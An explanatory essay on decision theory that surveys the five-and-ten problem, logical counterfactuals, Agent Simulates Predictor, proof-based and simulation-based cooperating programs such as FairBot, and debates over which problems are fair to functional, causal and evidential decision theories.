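People don't seem to get stuck like this. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski asks the reader to imagine knowing that they will take the $10 and then wondering what would happen if they took the $5. They might conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because they take the $10 anyway. The agent's equally absurd belief is about the better option.

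UDT avoids the trap by searching from the best outcome to the worst, so it looks for a way to get $10 before considering anything less. If it found a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, which would make PA inconsistent. It does find a proof that taking the $10 leads to $10. An agent that compares average payoffs lacks this protection because it needs an estimate for each action before it can choose.

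One remedy, the chicken rule, has the agent do something else whenever it proves that it will take a particular action. If its proof system is consistent, the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, and so can't derive empty statements from that knowledge. Garrabrant points out that this may fail for a prover that doesn't draw every conclusion from what it has proved. Such a prover might fail to prove "I take the $5" but prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and still complete the loop.

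Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns what happens. Garrabrant objects that some actions are irreversible, such as the agent switching itself off. Taking an action at random can also have different results from taking it because it looks best, especially if someone else is predicting the agent.

Telling the agent to ignore proofs about its own action isn't enough either. In another of Garrabrant's examples, two agents with the same source code each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. An agent that ignores proofs about itself could still prove by Löb's theorem that the other agent takes the $5, which gives it a reason to do the same.

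### Why logical counterfactuals remain unsolved

The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs to know what would follow if its algorithm returned an answer that it doesn't return. Saying that nothing sensible follows, because the situation is impossible, doesn't help the agent decide, and saying that anything follows is worse. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to pick out the useful answer.

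Soares and Fallenstein first consider extending the graphs used for CDT. The agent's algorithm becomes a point on the graph, with arrows to every place where its output matters, and the agent works out what would change if that point had a different value. The right graph is clear for an exact copy of the agent, but less clear if the copy is written in another programming language or its code is disguised. If the other player does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, we can draw one arrow to that player from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. But nobody has a general method for finding such a graph in a detailed description of the world. It is even less clear how to handle algorithms that resemble the agent's without referring to it.

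Using probabilities instead of proofs brings back the earlier problem of options with probability zero. If A() returned a policy with probability zero, some law of logic would have to fail. Soares and Fallenstein ask which law that would be and how its failure would affect other algorithms, but they aren't sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

Schwarz wonders why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents are possible, so this supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to rule it out by assuming that an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) is certain that it uses FDT and holds this fixed in every supposition. His proposal avoids supposing something impossible, but we would still need to know which facts about twins and predictors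 change when an agent supposes that it is a different kind of agent.

Demski later took a different approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He compares the problem to the origins of probability theory, where it helped to set aside which beliefs are correct and look for rules that any sensible set of beliefs must obey. He argues for one such rule, which favours evidential decision theory (EDT): what an agent expects if it were to act should equal what it expects given that it does act. An agent that breaks this rule will accept some series of bets that is sure to lose it money overall.

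But a problem called Troll Bridge counts against computing the first expectation from the second. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when a troll blows it up is worth -10. The troll does this only if the agent crosses as a random experiment, so an agent that crossed because crossing looked best would be safe.

Suppose the agent had proved that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would lead to −10. Again, the claim is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore refuses to cross, however optimistic it was at the start.

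Demski suggests making the two expectations equal in real situations but letting them differ inside a supposition. The agent could then suppose there is a proof that crossing is bad and still expect 10 from crossing. It would cross within the supposition, so the argument that leads to Löb's theorem would fail. It is hard to find a rule that keeps the expectations equal whenever the situation is real. Demski thought such a rule was achievable, but he hadn't constructed one.

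### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the better-informed party does worse. The agent uses UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely, so it can compute what the predictor concluded. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power it has, and doesn't simulate the agent.

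After running the simulation, the agent knows whether the predictor filled the opaque box. It treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more either way. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details of the simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

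In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev turned the story into a model with limits on proofs. The agent goes through all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor goes through proofs only up to a much shorter length N, but it has an extra axiom, which is that the agent's proof system is consistent. It can then reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X.
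2. It will therefore prove that taking one box pays X and taking both pays X + $1,000.
3. It will take one box only if it also proves that doing so pays more than X + $1,000.
4. If it did take one box after that, its proof system would give two different payoffs for the same act and would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out.
5. The agent will therefore take both boxes, and the opaque box should stay empty.

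Every proof the agent finds is correct. If the agent makes a mistake, it is in treating the forecast as a fixed fact about the world, although the predictor made the forecast by considering how the agent would use it. When a UDT agent chooses a policy, it sets aside what it has observed but not what it has worked out by thinking. A UDT agent that works as intended could see through a glass lid that a box is empty and still take one box as part of a good policy, whereas an agent that calculated that the box was empty would take both. According to Wei Dai, the agent needs to be "logically updateless", which means setting aside some of its own calculations too.

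Some people think the problem is a trick because, if the agent can compute the forecast, the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and nobody blames an agent for taking both boxes from a rock. Dai replies that the predictor isn't a rock, because it reasons about the agent's design and would reach a different conclusion about a different design. He thinks the human in the integer-sum game reasons in the same way when she demands $9. The disagreement over the predictor bears on whether the problem is fair. Dai still counted both problems as unsolved about thirteen years after people first listed them as open.

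The outcome depends on whether the agent's proof system can prove the predictor's sound, as well as on speed. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs of any length in PA, while the agent searches for proofs of limited length in ZFC, a stronger system based on set theory. ZFC can prove that every theorem of PA is true. The agent can then prove that the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million.

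If the agent and the predictor swap proof systems and computing limits, the agent takes both boxes. It can now compute the forecast directly, and it reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent. Because the swap changes both the agent's computing power and its reason to trust the forecast, we can't tell which change makes it take both boxes. If the cause is the lack of trust, one could argue that the agent is right to take both.

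People who worked on the problem in 2011 agreed that it would help if the agent declined to simulate the predictor, but they wanted a general decision theory that would determine when to stop, not an exception for one puzzle. Someone proposed letting the agent reason about the length of its own proofs. It might prove that using any proof above a certain length leaves it with only $1,000. Slepnev's agent could find such a proof, but its rule for choosing would still use the longer proofs it had found. Finding the forecast does no harm if the agent can ignore it afterwards.

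### Choosing a policy before computing too much

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) divides the agent's thinking into two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its early probabilities for mathematical statements to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to turn the later beliefs into an action.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent chooses its policy before it can compute the predictor's forecast. The predictor has enough time to reproduce that choice, so it bases its forecast on the chosen policy. When choosing, the agent still expects the forecast to match its policy, so taking one box looks better than taking both. It takes one box even after it later computes the forecast.

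The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills the opaque box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95 per cent likely, the agent should take one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise. The agent then gets the million every time, plus up to $50 on average from the other box. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, each percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10, so it should always take one box.

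The method also solves the five-and-ten problem, because the agent explores enough to learn what the $10 is worth. It handles the version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with an unknown mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. The agent agrees to pay as long as it chooses its policy before it can work out the digit.

The main drawback is that someone has to decide how long the first stage lasts. If it is too short, the agent commits itself while its beliefs are still chaotic, and if it is too long, the agent may already know the forecast or the digit. In some problems the forecast may be so easy to compute that the agent learns it before its other beliefs make sense, and then no length works. Demski offers no principled way to choose and calls the method a "dirty trick". A commenter added that an agent that ignores too much of what it knows might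 give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate.

Demski gives an example in which an agent might learn too soon even that it exists. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is costly, but the agent would rather plant than never exist. If it chooses a policy before it knows that it exists, it plants the flowers. If its starting axioms imply its existence, it has no reason to plant them.

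The method fails on Troll Bridge however short the first stage is. If the first stage grows at all as the agent gets more computing time, the agent eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad and stops crossing. The agent also can't choose a better policy after thinking longer unless its original policy allows it.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Reasoning about other programs can also let two players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and returns an action. Language models can write such programs too. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

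The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot is fragile. McAfee and Howard came up with it independently in the 1980s, but Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula, so the two programs would defect against each other. Adding a list of approved programs to CliqueBot wouldn't be enough, because its author would have to think of every suitable partner beforehand. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that could recognise a cooperative opponent without advance agreement.

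Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. When FairBot plays against itself, each copy cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from the source code, so by the theorem, PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Slepnev first proved this result, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument in showing that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

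The five-and-ten agent and FairBot each make a claim true by acting on a proof of it. This causes the five-and-ten agent to fail, but it helps FairBot succeed because the claim is about cooperation and because FairBot only has to prove what the other program does, not what would happen if FairBot itself acted differently.

The two FairBots don't have to be identical. Let A mean that one cooperates and B that the other does. If A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The argument works even if the programs are written in different languages, and often if they use different proof systems. It also works when each program searches only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

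FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. To fix this, LaVictoire and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

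To check that an opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this axiom to confirm that FairBot or another PrudentBot passes the test. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

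The table gives the payoff to the program on the left against each program along the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program here, but CliqueBot does better than PrudentBot against copies of CliqueBot. Some people dislike PrudentBot because it exploits CooperateBot, which always cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues jokingly reply that a cold virus is a kind of CooperateBot, since it could have mutated and put you in hospital but hardly ever does, and few people feel they should repay it by infecting their friends.

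A designer who accepts CDT can agree with these results, because submitting FairBot causes an opposing FairBot to cooperate. Such a designer can likewise agree with the results about blackmailers who read source code.

### Simulating instead of proving

If the other program is a large neural network, an agent may well be unable to prove anything about it. Simulating it is often easier, but two programs that each start by simulating the other will never finish.

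In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed εGroundedFairBot, a program that avoids an endless chain of simulations by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies that program's action. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates as well. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

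A defector can still exploit the program occasionally. Against DefectBot, the program gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1, and DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε. As long as ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 DefectBot would get by cooperating.

If three programs use this design and each simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating only one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always help. In the paper's example, all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. Player 2 gets 11 by defecting alone, and still gets 8 if player 1 defects to punish them. Player 2's payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 defects as well. Player 1 can't tell from a single simulation whether another player is defecting to gain an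 advantage or to punish someone else.

The solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to pick a time step in an imaginary repeated game. If it picks the first step, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players at earlier steps by giving them the sequence with numbers removed from the start. It then responds to the whole history, so it can take into account who defected first. A simulated program can't tell that it is being simulated, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

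With shared random numbers, such programs can support any combination of average payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can't support everything that exact-copy programs like CliqueBot can, although it works in their three-player example.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) compares simulation-based and proof-based programs. The simulation-based programs test an opponent against CooperateBot and DefectBot, neither of which needs to simulate anyone. The proof-based programs in a given match all search for proofs up to the same length k. This makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out the unequal limits that cause the problem in Agent Simulates Predictor.

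Even when players can read each other's programs, they may not agree on how to divide the gains. In the integer-sum game, suppose each player submits a program that writes 5 if the other program is identical and 10 otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing programs. This is also true when one program writes 9 and the other writes 1 when they face each other, and each writes 10 against any other program. If both players submit programs designed to get 9, they get nothing.

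## Deciding whether a bad result counts against the decision theory

Two programs that each hold out for $9 in the integer-sum game leave with nothing, and an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually leaves with $1,000. Results like these might show that the agent reasons badly, or only that somebody built a problem in which good reasoning doesn't pay. Four questions help to tell which:

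- Would an agent that behaved identically for different reasons get the same payoff?
- Would the agent have gained by changing its disposition beforehand?
- Did it turn down a better option, or did it have worse options than the agents who did better?
- Which other procedure would have done better, and what would that procedure lose elsewhere?

### Fair problems

It is easy to invent a problem that a given theory fails. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Agents that use functional decision theory (FDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) get nothing, whatever they do. In another example, a predictor rewards exactly those agents that always choose the action whose name comes first in the alphabet, but their success doesn't show that alphabetical order is a good guide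 to action.

People can rig a problem against any decision theory, so no theory does best on every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all fair problems, and they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one on which it does worse.

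One way to apply the definition is to replace the agent with a lookup table that lists the action the agent would take for each observation, and see whether the payoff changes. The mind reader would stop paying, because a table doesn't follow EDT. Newcomb's predictor would treat the table and the agent the same, because she cares only whether they take one box.

Some payoffs depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. A blackmailer who reads source code doesn't threaten agents that would refuse, so those agents never receive a demand. This problem still counts as fair, because the table has an entry for receiving a demand and the blackmailer responds to that entry. But Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't call it fair if an agent's payoff in one problem depended on what it would do in a different problem.

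They also admit a gap in the definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent, Fiona, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and a CDT agent might win. They suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes people for acting like a CDT agent, but they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

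Schwarz thinks the definition begs the question. A defender of CDT can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" covers whatever the agent's behaviour is evidence for, EDT will often beat FDT. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but says it is tailored to FDT.

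Demski offered a more precise standard in the comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He considers problems that can be drawn as a tree of chance events and decisions by a single agent. Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy with the highest expected utility at the start of the tree. The tree can't record which theory produced the policy, so it can't represent an unfair problem. This gives "UDT does best" a clear meaning, but it won't persuade a defender of CDT, who doesn't agree that acts should be judged from the start of the tree.

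### Payoffs that depend on how an agent computes

Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to classify. A UDT agent that can compute its predictor's forecast takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while a weaker agent might have got $1,000,000. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, the LessWrong user Chris_Leong doubted that it was fair, because the predictor can reliably predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough.

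The lookup table example shows that whether a problem is fair depends on its details. Suppose someone replaces the powerful agent with a table that outputs "one box", and the predictor then fills the opaque box. The predictor was responding to what the agent would do, so the problem is as fair as Newcomb's. But suppose the agent also takes one box, after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, and the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't finish its forecast. The table then gets the million and the agent gets nothing, although both took one box. Drescher's original problem is closer to the fair version, because his predictor correctly foresees that the agent will take both boxes.

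One person who replied to Leong imagined a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the source code looked like, which makes the problem look fair. Another had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, including the single-agent trees, but couldn't fit Agent Simulates Predictor into any of them.

A commenter who claimed that they, not Slepnev, had invented the integer-sum game asked why anyone would want a definition that excludes the problem. They preferred to look for the theory with the best trade-offs across the problems that people and their AI systems will actually face. Leong suspected that doing well on Agent Simulates Predictor would mean doing badly on other problems. The commenter replied that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faced and then use whichever theory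 suited it. That agent would still have to recognise the problem before computing the forecast, or be able to ignore the forecast afterwards.

Leong accepted that unfair problems can matter. He pointed out that in some games the other players have a reason to remove anyone who becomes too rational, and that an agent has to cope with this whether or not it is fair.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

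If Newcomb's predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000. One-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. The philosopher David Lewis took this question as the title of a 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Lewis argued that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper had before him.

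*Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft section of a LessWrong FAQ, quotes a version of this reply that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1999. Rachel takes both boxes, and Irene, who took one, asks her why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the predictor knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but she is wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks anyone standing in front of the boxes should take both. If she could have changed her type before the predictor filled the boxes, she would have had good reason to.

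The FAQ compares this with a version of the smoking example in which the gene causes a taste for chewing gum. A non-chewer who asked, "If you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?" would only have been lucky.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking example to show how the cases differ. If a CDT agent were offered a way to bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes her forecast, it would accept at once, because this would make the million much more likely. It would decline an offer to bind it not to smoke, because this wouldn't make it any healthier. One-boxers are therefore rich because of their disposition, while the disposition not to smoke only accompanies whatever keeps non-smokers healthy.

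Rachel can accept all of this, since she already agreed that she would have gained by changing her type. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price think her reply misses the point. They argue that if everyone knows a strategy that is irrational under CDT does better on average, it is rational to play that strategy. Watching more people play wouldn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether a rational act is the best one given what is already in the boxes or the one that belongs to the best strategy.

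Rachel's answer only works if the people who did better had better options. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that tests CDT where the options are the same, based on an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death perfectly predicts whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and waits for him in whichever city he chooses. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. He will die either way, so he should stay and save the $1,000.

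A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed, so it wants to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee. One procedure Joyce proposed for such cases leaves it almost evenly divided between the two. If someone offers to sell it a truly random coin for $1, following the coin would give it an even chance of surviving, because Death can't predict the toss. But the CDT agent already rates its other options as if they gave it an even chance, so it won't pay even a dollar. Every agent in this problem gets the same offer, and those that turn it down die.

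In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use counterexamples to both CDT and EDT to argue for FDT. Schwarz says most defenders of CDT wouldn't agree that their theory gets these cases wrong, and he has published his own answer to the coin example. A defender who wants to resist that example has to explain why refusing the coin is reasonable, not just say that Death rewards irrationality.

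### The Bomb case

MacAskill constructed a case in which the FDT agent seems to choose disastrously. You face two open boxes and must take one. The Left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn to death. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

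Before the prediction, taking Left looks like the better policy unless preventing one death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Out of a trillion trillion people disposed to take Left, about one would burn to death and the rest would pay nothing. The same number disposed to take Right would pay $100 each.

An agent facing the bomb will certainly die if it takes Left and pays $100 if it takes Right. CDT and EDT agents take Right, while an FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain of the situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility.

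The two calculations give different results because they cover different people. The one made before the prediction covers everyone who enters the set-up, while the one made in front of the bomb covers only people who find a bomb. People disposed to take Left find a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so hardly any of them are in the second group, and all of those few die.

Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, lost, and then called the bet irrational. A critic can answer that the gambler has already lost, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take Right. More broadly, Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents get into it. The predictor's error rate shows that other outcomes were possible, and he thinks those should count. If the problem said only that one box holds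 a bomb and the other costs $100, an FDT agent would also pay the $100.

MacAskill also doubts that anyone should judge choices by what seemed likely beforehand. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. You should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy beforehand is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Choosing a policy in advance still lets you use new evidence, and it gives a different answer from ordinary updating only when a predictor or a copy responds to the policy itself.

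A further detail matters, which one commenter noticed was missing from the problem. The predictor ran a simulation, but MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw. Assume that everyone takes Left if it is empty:

| If you find a bomb, you would | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees an empty Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | You almost always pay nothing, and die once in a trillion trillion cases | The same |
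| Take Right | You almost always pay $100 | You almost always pay nothing, and pay $100 once in a trillion trillion cases |

If the simulation sees an empty box, taking Right when there is a bomb is the better policy from both standpoints. UDT recommends it too, so this case is not a counterexample to it. The two standpoints favor different policies only if the simulation sees a bomb.

In that case you might be the simulation, and defenders of FDT often use this to explain why taking Left makes sense. The commenter pointed out that this explanation doesn't work for someone who cares only about themselves. The same is true of the explanation that a CDT agent takes one box because it might be a simulation. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking one person in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem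 for applying UDT to humans, but less of a problem for AI, because designers needn't make an AI selfish in this way.

Someone else suggested that a person who finds the bomb has probably been misled about the predictor. Suppose there is a small chance s that whoever set up the boxes puts a bomb in Left regardless of the prediction, and that avoiding death is worth $10 million. A policy of taking Left then costs about $10 million times s on average, which is more than the $100 cost of taking Right once s is above 1 in 100,000. Few people could be confident that s is lower than that. An updateless agent with realistic doubts might therefore take Right, and some of the horror at FDT's answer may come from doubts that the problem tells us to ignore.

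### Whether FDT gives a definite answer

We can't judge a theory by its result in a problem until we know what it recommends there, and MacAskill argues that with FDT we often don't. For example, a predictor might simulate no one and know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That link is merely statistical, so it seems an FDT agent should take both boxes, although FDT's supporters wanted a theory that recommends taking one.

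Demski replies that two-boxing may be the right answer against such a crude predictor. He also thinks a good theory of logical counterfactuals might find some dependence even here. If 10 per cent of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose, supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that the whole 10 per cent did. But that may be too few people to change the prediction.

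MacAskill then imagines changing a mere cause, such as a gene, bit by bit until it becomes a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would make an FDT agent switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that every theory has such jumps, since a tiny change in value can make one option better than another. But an agent that chooses wrongly near one of those jumps loses almost nothing. In MacAskill's case, a million dollars could depend on whether something barely counts as a predictor, so Demski's reply only partly answers the objection.

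He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two objects run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, but different things if it has its usual meaning. FDT's advice about a twin or a simulation would then depend on how somebody interprets the symbols.

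Demski calls this a big challenge. He hopes for an answer partly because he thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on which computations are happening. Until there is an answer, anyone who counts FDT's successes is relying partly on their own sense of what depends on what.

### What counts as winning

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get more utility, and MacAskill lists several things they might mean. They could be comparing agents' results over their lifetimes, their average results if a problem is repeated, or only their results in fair problems. They sometimes also count what an agent would get in possible worlds other than its own. Which agents get more utility also depends on the environment. MacAskill would want his child to follow a different theory in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake.

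MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to characters, like the defenders of CDT who would still build an agent that refuses blackmail. Demski replies that CDT would still advise an agent to use a different theory for many later problems, while FDT would recommend itself, and he considers CDT's instability a fault. In the dispute over *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), one side insists that decision theory is only about which decisions are wise, not about dispositions or how to program an AI. The other side objects that this settles the argument by definition.

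Schwarz gives a blackmail case in which the verdict depends on the measure used. A blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent might refuse because refusers are less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz answers that this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived.

A commenter accused Schwarz of misstating FDT, which does tell an agent to pay if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so their agent refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent. (They say the agent pays at 0.011 per cent, but refusing would then cost only $110,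 so they probably meant 0.11.) If the demand were $1, as in Schwarz's case, and the threat stayed the same, an FDT agent would pay unless the error rate was below one in a million. Schwarz replied that he needs only one case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough for the agent to refuse, and such cases exist.

Another defender argued that with a perfect predictor, the situations in which FDT does worse can't happen, because a blackmailer would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz replied that he meant fallible predictors. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of problems, however they arose, and on that test selfish CDT agents generally win. This is the opposite of Demski's principle about Bomb, and Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is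 the right one.

He also points out that a designer can get much of the benefit claimed for FDT by changing what a CDT agent wants. In his version of the twin game, two silent prisoners serve one year each, two who confess serve five each, and if only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. If each prisoner cares equally about both sentences, staying silent is never worse. When the twin stays silent, the total is two years if the prisoner also stays silent and ten if the prisoner confesses. When the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Similarly, an agent too proud to give in will deter blackmailers who know about its pride.

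One reader objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy. It can also leave the agent worse off. A proud agent would refuse even an attacker who can't read its character and will carry out the threat if refused, whereas an FDT agent that knew this would pay.

### Procreation and a borrowed reputation

Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to test whether FDT agents do worse even when nobody predicts or threatens them. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might not exist, so an FDT agent in his position has children.

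Suppose a life without children is worth 100, a miserable life with children is worth 90, and never existing is worth 0. FDT's recommendation depends on d, the chance that the agent wouldn't have existed if FDT had recommended having no children. Under FDT, having children is worth 90 and having none is worth 100(1 − d), so an FDT agent has children if d is above 0.1. A CDT agent takes his existence as given, so he has no children and gets 100.

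One reader replied that the two men don't face the same problem. If the FDT agent chose to have no children, he might never have been born. The CDT agent can have none and still exist, because his father followed a different theory from his. This is much like the game that punishes people for acting like Fiona.

Others doubted that the story is coherent. The father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way unless the grandfather had faced the choice too, and so on back. The first ancestor in the chain would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. But if the objection shows that the father must have been deciding about something different, d falls to zero and the FDT agent has no children either.

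A reader of Schwarz's post suggested a similar case with small sums of money. As Schwarz reconstructs it, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. Before paying him, she worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her. If FDT had told him to keep it, she would have given him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 for returning the $9 with $10 for keeping it, so he returns it, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps all $20.

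Alice doesn't need to know which theory Fred follows, so she isn't punishing him for using FDT. But her payment depends on what FDT recommends rather than on what Fred will do, and a CDT agent benefits from a recommendation it doesn't follow. If she had predicted Fred's own choice, the CDT agent would have got $10 and the FDT agent $11. Someone who presents such a case should say whether the other party is responding to the agent or to a theory the agent happens to use.

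### Losing to a rock

Whether the agent in the integer-sum game loses by leaving with an extra dollar depends on what else it could have got. In the game of Chicken from the 2015 thread, a driver who swerves to avoid a car with a rock on its accelerator loses the game but still makes the right choice, because the alternative is a crash.

The commenters also argued over whether the rock wins. One thought winning requires preferences, which a rock doesn't have. Another said you could describe the rock as wanting to win but unable to act, and its behaviour would be the same. The first commenter answered that this makes the example trivial, because in the same sense you lose to gravity whenever you decide not to jump off a roof. Someone else pointed out that a driver who panics or reacts slowly has preferences and can still have the rock's advantage.

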